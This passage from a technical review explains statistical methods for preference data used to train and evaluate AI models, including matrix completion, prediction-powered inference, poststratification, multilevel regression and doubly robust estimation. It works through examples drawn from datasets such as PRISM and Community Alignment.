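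The real data consisted of 225 conversations between people and an AI system, scored from 1 to 4 on nine criteria. At most three of the 24 human judges scored each conversation, and one AI judge scored them all. For 25 test conversations, the researchers hid all 666 human scores and left only the AI's. The table shows the log-loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual score. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to all four scores gives 1.39.

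| Training conversations | Marformer | Statistical model of judges and items | Average habits of each judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 1.38 |
| 175 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

With ten conversations, the Marformer did worse than guessing because it gave high probabilities to wrong scores. With 175, it gave the actual score a typical probability of about 37 percent, a modest improvement over the 33 percent from a prediction based only on each judge's habits on each criterion. All the judges in this test also appeared in the training data, so the result doesn't apply to new judges.

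These probabilities can help a developer decide which score to buy next. Suppose a developer must choose between two models, the first has a 60 percent chance of being better, and choosing the worse one loses 1 unit. Choosing the first model now has an expected loss of 0.4 units. One more score has an even chance of raising the first model's probability to 90 percent or lowering it to 30 percent. The developer would keep the first model at 90 percent, with an expected loss of 0.1, and switch at 30 percent, with an expected loss of 0.3. The average is 0.2, so the score is worth up to 0.2 units. If the score could only move the probability to 65 or 55 percent, it would be worth nothing, because the developer would choose the first model either way.

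Singh and colleagues suggest ranking possible scores by their value minus their cost, divided by their cost. They leave testing a complete rule for choosing scores to later work. Such a rule would conflict with their training method, which they justify only for scores that are missing completely at random. They didn't verify that assumption for the real data.

### How errors carry over into averages

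An inaccurate completed table can still give an accurate average. If half the predictions are 10 points too high and half are 10 points too low, the overall average is exactly right, but if all of them are 10 points too high, so is the average. *On Inferences from Completed Data* (Haddock, Molitor and colleagues, 2019) proves that the error in the overall average is never larger than the average size of the errors in the cells. In the paper's simulated tables, the averages were often exactly right with fewer observed cells than it took to recover the whole table.

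Haddock and colleagues also compared random gaps with gaps that depended on the answer, using simulated tables and a survey of patients with Lyme disease. When zeros were more likely to be missing, a method that pushed missing cells toward zero often beat completion from tables with random gaps, provided that enough cells were observed. But using this method requires knowing which answers are more likely to be missing, and the researchers tuned it using the complete table. A developer who doesn't know why raters skipped a prompt has neither that knowledge nor a complete table.

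The penalty causes errors that don't cancel, because it pulls predictions in a consistent direction. Fan and colleagues remove this bias by adjusting the predicted log-odds of the people who judged a given pair:

corrected log-odds = predicted log-odds + (choice − p) / (s × p × (1 − p))

Here the choice is 1 for A and 0 for B, p is the predicted chance that the rater chooses A, and s is the probability that the rater judged the pair. Raters who did not judge the pair keep their predicted log-odds. Suppose the model predicts 50 percent for all 1,000 raters, a random 100 of them judge the pair, and 60 choose A. Each choice of A adds 20 to that rater's log-odds and each choice of B subtracts 20, so the average log-odds over all 1,000 raters rise from 0 to 0.40. If every rater has a 60 percent chance of choosing A, the true log-odds are 0.405.

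Fan and colleagues prove that the corrected average has a valid confidence interval, for the whole population or for a recorded group such as one age range. With two more steps, they also get a confidence interval for a single person's preference. The corrected average estimates the mean of people's log-odds, which is proportional to average utility.

The adjustment works only if the predictions are close to the truth. In the population where 60 percent mildly preferred B and 40 percent strongly preferred A, a model that doesn't distinguish the two groups would predict a 46.9 percent chance of choosing A for every rater. The votes match that prediction, so the correction is zero and the average log-odds stay at −0.12, although the true average is 0.8. Completion has to separate the groups first, which takes several judgments per rater.

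### Correcting predictions with real judgments

For a simple share of votes, even poor predictions do no harm if the developer also has a random sample of real judgments. The method, prediction-powered inference, adds the average error in that sample to the average prediction:

corrected share = average prediction over everything + average of (real judgment − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a model predicts that people would choose response A on 70 percent of 10,000 prompts. The developer picks 500 of the prompts at random and asks a different random person about each. On those 500, the model predicts 71 percent, but only 60 percent of the people choose A. The model's prediction is 11 points too high on this sample, so the corrected share for all the prompts is 70 − 11 = 59 percent. Treating the predictions as real judgments on the other 9,500 prompts would give 69 percent, with a calculated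 standard error of only about half a point.

How much the predictions help depends on their correlation with the real judgments. The formula for using one prompt to predict another also applies here, provided the predictions are given the best weight. The table assumes that choices and predictions both split evenly between A and B.

| Accuracy of predictions | Correlation | Value of 500 real judgments |
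|---|---|---|
| 58%, like VPL on difficult PRISM pairs | 0.16 | 512 judgments |
| 85%, like CoPL's vectors on known responses | 0.70 | 935 judgments |

At 58 percent accuracy, 10,000 predictions are worth about 12 extra judgments.

The model must not be trained on the judgments used to check it. If it had memorized them, it would show no error on them, and the correction would be zero. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the sample into several parts and predicts the judgments in each part with a model fitted to the others.

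The rows of CollabEval's table are AI models, not people, and the columns are prompts. Older models have scores on most prompts, while new models have scores on only a random fraction. CollabEval fills in the missing scores with a low-rank method and then applies the correction. It tests this approach on five sets of scores covering instruction following, multiple-choice questions, question answering with sources, translation and software repair.

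When few prompts had scores, CollabEval's confidence intervals for a new model's average score were over 20 percent narrower than intervals based on the collected scores alone. On average, CollabEval needed scores on 45 percent of the prompts to match the ordinary average's precision with 60 percent. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true value about 90 percent of the time. Filling in the missing scores without a correction gave intervals that missed the true value too often, and it sometimes increased the error.

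Fisch and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing prompts. Independent sampling draws a separate random set for each new model, while paired sampling gives all new models the same set. The two worked equally well for estimating one model's average, but paired sampling was clearly better for estimating the difference between two new models, because the difficulty of each prompt largely cancels out. If the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.6, pairing cuts the standard error of a simple difference by 37 percent. Comparing two groups of raters on the same prompts should help for the same reason.

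Preference data would probably gain less from this approach than model scores do, because CollabEval relies on older models with nearly complete rows, and hardly any rater has judged most of the prompts in a large dataset. AI models could fill those rows cheaply as substitute raters, but Kirk and colleagues found serious differences between substitutes and people when they had GPT-4o play each of their participants, using that person's profile. The simulated participants ranked the four chatbots in roughly the same order as the real participants did, but they predicted individual judgments much less accurately than people's own repeated judgments did. They were also more alike than real people, and more influenced by where a response appeared on the screen.

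A random sample of human judgments can correct the average of such predictions, but it doesn't make the individual predictions more accurate. The sample must still include many different people, with enough from each small group that the developer wants to describe.

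## How are results carried from the raters to a wider population?

An analyst can generalize results from the raters to a wider population by weighting the judgments so that each group counts in proportion to its share of that population. This works only if the analyst knows how large the groups are and the raters in each group judge like the rest of that group. Assigning prompts to raters at random does not replace weighting, because it makes the judgments representative only of the people who were hired.

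### Three samples in one dataset

A preference dataset contains a sample of people, a sample of prompts, and a sample of cells from the rater-by-prompt matrix. Any of the three can be unrepresentative even when the other two are representative. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that if the collector draws m raters independently from a population, the share of them who prefer a response is an unbiased estimate of the population's share p, with variance p(1 − p)/m. A vendor's contractors and a website's visitors are not drawn this way.

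Take the earlier population, in which half the people love brevity and half love detail. Suppose brevity lovers are only 20 percent of the raters, and the developer assigns every prompt at random. The share of judgments favoring the concise answer is then:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%

In the wider population, 60 percent prefer concise answers. Random assignment prevents a false difference between coding and medical prompts, but on both topics the reward model learns a score difference of 0.32 in favor of long answers instead of 0.41 in favor of concise ones.

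The covariance formula for biased assignment also applies to bias in who becomes a rater, with w as a person's relative chance of becoming one. Si (2020), in *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, gives the same formula for surveys. In the example, w is 0.4 for brevity lovers and 1.6 for detail lovers, so the bias is −18 points.

The choice of prompts can also limit how far results generalize. For part of Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write the prompts and told it to avoid politics, health and several other sensitive subjects. Averages over those prompts would not justify conclusions about political questions, however the raters were chosen.

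### Weighting the raters

Poststratification is the simplest correction. The analyst sorts raters into groups after the collection and gives each rater a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

Each brevity lover gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each detail lover gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. With 20 brevity lovers and 80 detail lovers, the weighted share choosing the concise answer is (20 × 2.5 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.625 × 0.3)/100, or 60 percent. A developer can train a reward model the same way, by multiplying the loss on each judgment by the rater's weight. Weighting corrects the vote share, but it can still rank responses differently from average utility.

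Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, duplicate judgments from underrepresented raters instead of weighting them. They simulated a population split equally between people more likely and people less likely to call a tweet offensive, with each group's chance shifted by 5 to 30 percentage points. A representative training set had six ratings per tweet from each group. An unbalanced set had six from the less sensitive group and three from the more sensitive group, and they corrected the imbalance by including those three twice.

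Models trained on unbalanced data gave probabilities further from the true share of people who found a tweet offensive than models trained on representative data did, and the error grew as the groups diverged. Models trained on the corrected data had about the same error as those trained on representative data. Accuracy at predicting a yes-or-no label hardly differed between the training sets, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The correction didn't help with hate speech, which was rare in the data, except for some signs of improvement on ambiguous tweets.

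Both methods assume that the raters in each group represent the rest of the group, which is a strong assumption because an analyst usually knows people's age or occupation but not their taste. Suppose people over 50 are half the population but 20 percent of the raters. In the population, 70 percent of older people and 30 percent of younger people love brevity, but among the raters the figures are only 60 and 20 percent, because people who take rating work differ from others their age. The raw share of raters choosing the concise answer is 47 percent. Weighting by age raises it to 54 percent, which is still 6 points below the population's 60 percent. In Si's terms, weighting removes the covariance between groups but leaves the covariance within them.

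### Thin cells

Copying or upweighting a few people's judgments doesn't add information about their group. The table shows what happens to 100 judgments of one prompt as the share of raters who love brevity falls, again assuming the analyst knows who they are.

| Brevity lovers among 100 raters | Weight of each | Raw share | Weighted share | Standard error of weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
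| 50 | 1 | 60% | 60% | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 2.5 | 42% | 60% | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 10 | 33% | 60% | 7.1 points |
| 2 | 25 | 31% | 60% | 10.9 points |

With two brevity lovers, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 13 judgments split evenly between the groups. The weighted share is right on average, but in a single study it depends heavily on what those two people happened to choose.

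Weighting on several characteristics at once produces many cells, one for each combination of characteristics. A simulation by Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, used 51 states, 12 age groups and four income levels, which make 2,448 cells. *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017) found that most cells in a survey of 2,002 people were empty or sparse. Analysts often merge cells when this happens, with little theory to guide them.

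Multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP) handles thin cells by borrowing information from other people. First, the analyst fits a regression that predicts each cell's share from characteristics such as age and country. Then the analyst averages the cell estimates, weighting each by the number of people in that cell in the population. In its simplest version, the regression pulls each cell toward the overall share among the raters:

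cell estimate ≈ (cell's own share + δ × overall share) / (1 + δ)

δ = variance within the cell / (number of raters in the cell × variance between cells)

Suppose the variance is 0.20 within cells and 0.04 between them, so δ is 5 divided by the number of raters in the cell. Suppose also that 42 percent of all raters chose the concise answer. If a cell has two raters and both chose the concise answer, its estimate is 59 percent instead of 100. If a cell has 50 raters and 90 percent of them chose the concise answer, its estimate is 86 percent.

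The pull reduces random error, but here it moves estimates toward 42 percent, the biased figure the analyst wanted to correct. Si shows that this version can be biased even when ordinary poststratification isn't, although the bias is smaller than in the raw average. Better predictors reduce this bias. If the regression predicts 75 percent for people of that age and country, the estimate for the cell with two raters is 82 percent. Gao and colleagues also pull the estimates for neighboring age groups toward each other, which reduced bias in simulations where the sample underrepresented or overrepresented people aged 61 to 80.

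MRP has worked with very unusual samples. Si cites its use with a poll of 350,000 Xbox users for the 2012 US presidential election, but also notes that critics have found that its performance varies substantially. MRP needs the number of people in every cell of the population, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) warns that using estimated counts generally makes the results more variable. A census might supply counts by age and education, but a developer interested in chatbot users would need counts of those users, which may not be public.

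### Counting errors by rater

The formulas so far treat each judgment of a prompt as coming from a different person. When the analyst averages over prompts, one person may supply many judgments, and they tend to resemble one another. Leslie Kish's design effect shows how much this increases the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater. In the budget example, differences between raters accounted for 0.02 of a total variance of 0.25, so ρ is 0.08. If 60 raters each judge 100 different prompts, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.08 = 8.92. The 6,000 judgments give the same precision as about 673 independent ones, which is why the standard error in that example was 1.9 percentage points instead of 0.6.

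An analyst can calculate a cluster-robust standard error without knowing ρ, by adding up each rater's deviations from the average before squaring them. Suppose the average share choosing A is 60 percent, and a rater chooses A on all three of their prompts. Each deviation is 0.4. If the judgments were treated as independent, they would add 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 to the sum of squares, but summing the deviations first gives 1.2² = 1.44. For a rater who chooses A twice and B once, the deviations are 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6, and summing first reduces the contribution from 0.68 to 0.04. The analyst can instead resample whole raters, with all their judgments, and recalculate the weighted result each time. If many raters judge the same prompts and the analyst wants to generalize to new prompts, the calculation must also allow for the correlation between judgments of the same prompt.

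The number of raters limits precision more for a group's average than for the overall average. If 12 of the 60 raters are over 50, the average for that age group has a standard error of at least 4.1 points.

A simple average gives more weight to raters who do more work. Averaging each rater's results first, then averaging across raters, gives everyone equal weight. For the 44 inconsistent PRISM ratings discussed earlier, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the two averages differed by less than a point in each category. The difference could be larger in Community Alignment, where the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

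### A shift that many raters share

Cluster-robust errors and weights don't help when working conditions push many raters' judgments in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could happen to people who rate distressing material under pressure. They suggest that such raters may come to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of judgments come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing response A by δ (a different quantity from the δ in MRP), then:

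observed share = share without the shift + f × δ

In one illustrative case, f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, so the observed share rises by 3 percentage points. That is about two standard errors with 1,000 independent judgments and 19 with 100,000, so the larger study would make the wrong share look much more certain.

The paper separates this shift from the correlation it may create between raters. If raters work under shared conditions in groups of 200, each gives one judgment, and the correlation within a group is assumed to be 0.1, Kish's formula gives a design effect of 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 would then provide as much information as about 48 independent raters. Changing the correlation changes the precision but not the 3-point shift.

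A shift from 50 to 53 percent changes the fitted score difference by only 0.12. Training a language model on the scores can enlarge the effect. In the ideal case, the odds of one response over another change by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. At λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3.

All these figures are illustrative. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and the evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis. Their most direct test is whether preference for validating responses rises with exposure to distressing content, but it requires companies' private records. A developer could run a stronger test by randomizing when raters see distressing prompts and comparing their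 later choices on ordinary ones.

### When some judgments are less likely to be observed

A person may join a study and still leave many responses unrated. If the collector didn't set the chance of receiving each rating, an analyst has to estimate it. Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study a doubly robust estimator, which combines that estimated probability with a prediction of the missing rating:

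estimate = average over all items of [prediction + (rating − prediction) / probability]

The second term is zero for items without a rating. Prediction-powered inference has the same structure, but there the collector knows the probability because they drew the sample.

Suppose users would approve of 80 percent of 500 short answers and 40 percent of 500 long ones, or 60 percent overall. They rate 80 percent of the short answers but 20 percent of the long ones. The table shows each method's average estimate of the overall approval rate. The wrong prediction is 70 percent approval for every answer, and the wrong probability of being rated is 50 percent for every answer.

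| Method | Estimated approval |
|---|---|
| Average of the ratings received | 72% |
| Doubly robust, wrong prediction but right probabilities | 60% |
| Doubly robust, right predictions but wrong probability | 60% |
| Doubly robust, both wrong | 72% |

The estimator therefore needs only one of its two models to be right. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* notes that nobody has shown MRP to have this property. Zeng and colleagues extend the theory to data where ratings are clustered, for example by user, and the chance of a rating can depend on the earlier conversation. They also derive a cluster-robust standard error for the estimator. In their simulations, only intervals that used this standard error contained the true value 95 percent of the time, as intended.

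They illustrated the method on OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations with human ratings of qualities such as humor and toxicity. The dataset had 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees, each containing the replies that branch from one opening prompt. They hid some of the ratings, with a probability that depended on the message's content, so they could compare each estimate with the average over all the ratings, including the hidden ones.

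Averages of the remaining ratings were biased, and their confidence intervals missed the true values. The doubly robust estimates were closer. For humor, the interval that treated messages as independent still missed the true average, while the cluster-robust interval contained it. In a second test, where missingness depended on the conversation so far, the correction brought the estimates closer to the true values for quality, humor and toxicity. Allowing for clusters made the intervals at least 10 percent wider.

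The clusters here were conversations, not raters, and the researchers created the gaps in the ratings themselves, using recorded information. With real users, ratings may be missing not at random, which the correction can't fix. The correction also becomes unstable when some ratings have almost no chance of appearing. It doesn't account for people who never used the system, so the analyst would still have to weight the users to describe a wider population.

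### Collections that sampled their raters

Three collections chose their raters with a population in mind, and each has a different weak point.

| | People | Prompts | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 crowdworkers, including UK and US samples matched to census data | Each rater's own | One rater per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries, with 2,215 in balanced subsets | A fixed set and raters' own | At least ten raters on 2,582 prompts |
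| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 adults, nationally representative in five countries | 60 chosen by the researchers | 20 random prompts per person |

The survey comes closest to meeting the statistical conditions. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country to match the population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. About 1,000 people per country judged each prompt, so Zhang and colleagues could compare countries. They found that all five countries had similar distributions of preferences between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression, but that people within each country differed widely. The results cover 60 everyday prompts, which may not represent other topics.

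PRISM has a strong participant sample but little overlap in the prompts its raters judged. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained. Outside those countries, they set quotas so that world regions were similarly represented. All participants spoke English, and the full sample still leaned white, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces another multi-country dataset, describes PRISM as too small for training country-specific models.

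*Whose Gold?* (2026) points out that raters wrote their own prompts, so no two of them rated the same item and differences between groups could come from their topics. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using 6,669 conversations from people who had completed equal numbers of each conversation type. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than in the overall ranking of 21 models, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be noise.

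PRISM's census-matched samples let the researchers test how a panel's size and makeup affect its choice of a model for everyone. They drew panels of 10 to 100 people, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and looked at how the population rated it. Smaller panels more often picked a worse model. Panels of 100 American men picked models that served the US sample less well than those picked by 100 representative people. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that served the whole sample slightly better, but served people who weren't white less well. A high average can hide a loss to a minority even when the sample matches the population.

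Community Alignment adds the overlap that PRISM lacks but loses some representativeness. Zhang and colleagues asked the vendor to recruit raters who matched each country's generative AI users on age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the final pool deviated significantly from those targets. They built the balanced subsets afterward, balancing only age, gender and ethnicity. The vendor also required raters to know some English, so people who speak none are missing in every country.

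Ten raters per prompt are enough to show that people disagree, but too few to compare groups on one prompt. If the ten split evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' shares has a standard error of up to 32 percentage points. MultiPref has even fewer raters, with two experts and two crowdworkers per comparison. *Whose Gold?* reports that the two experts disagreed on 50.1 percent of items, so about half of the expert "majorities" depend on a tie-breaking rule. Averaging over many prompts makes group estimates more precise in both datasets, but the number of people in each group limits the gain.
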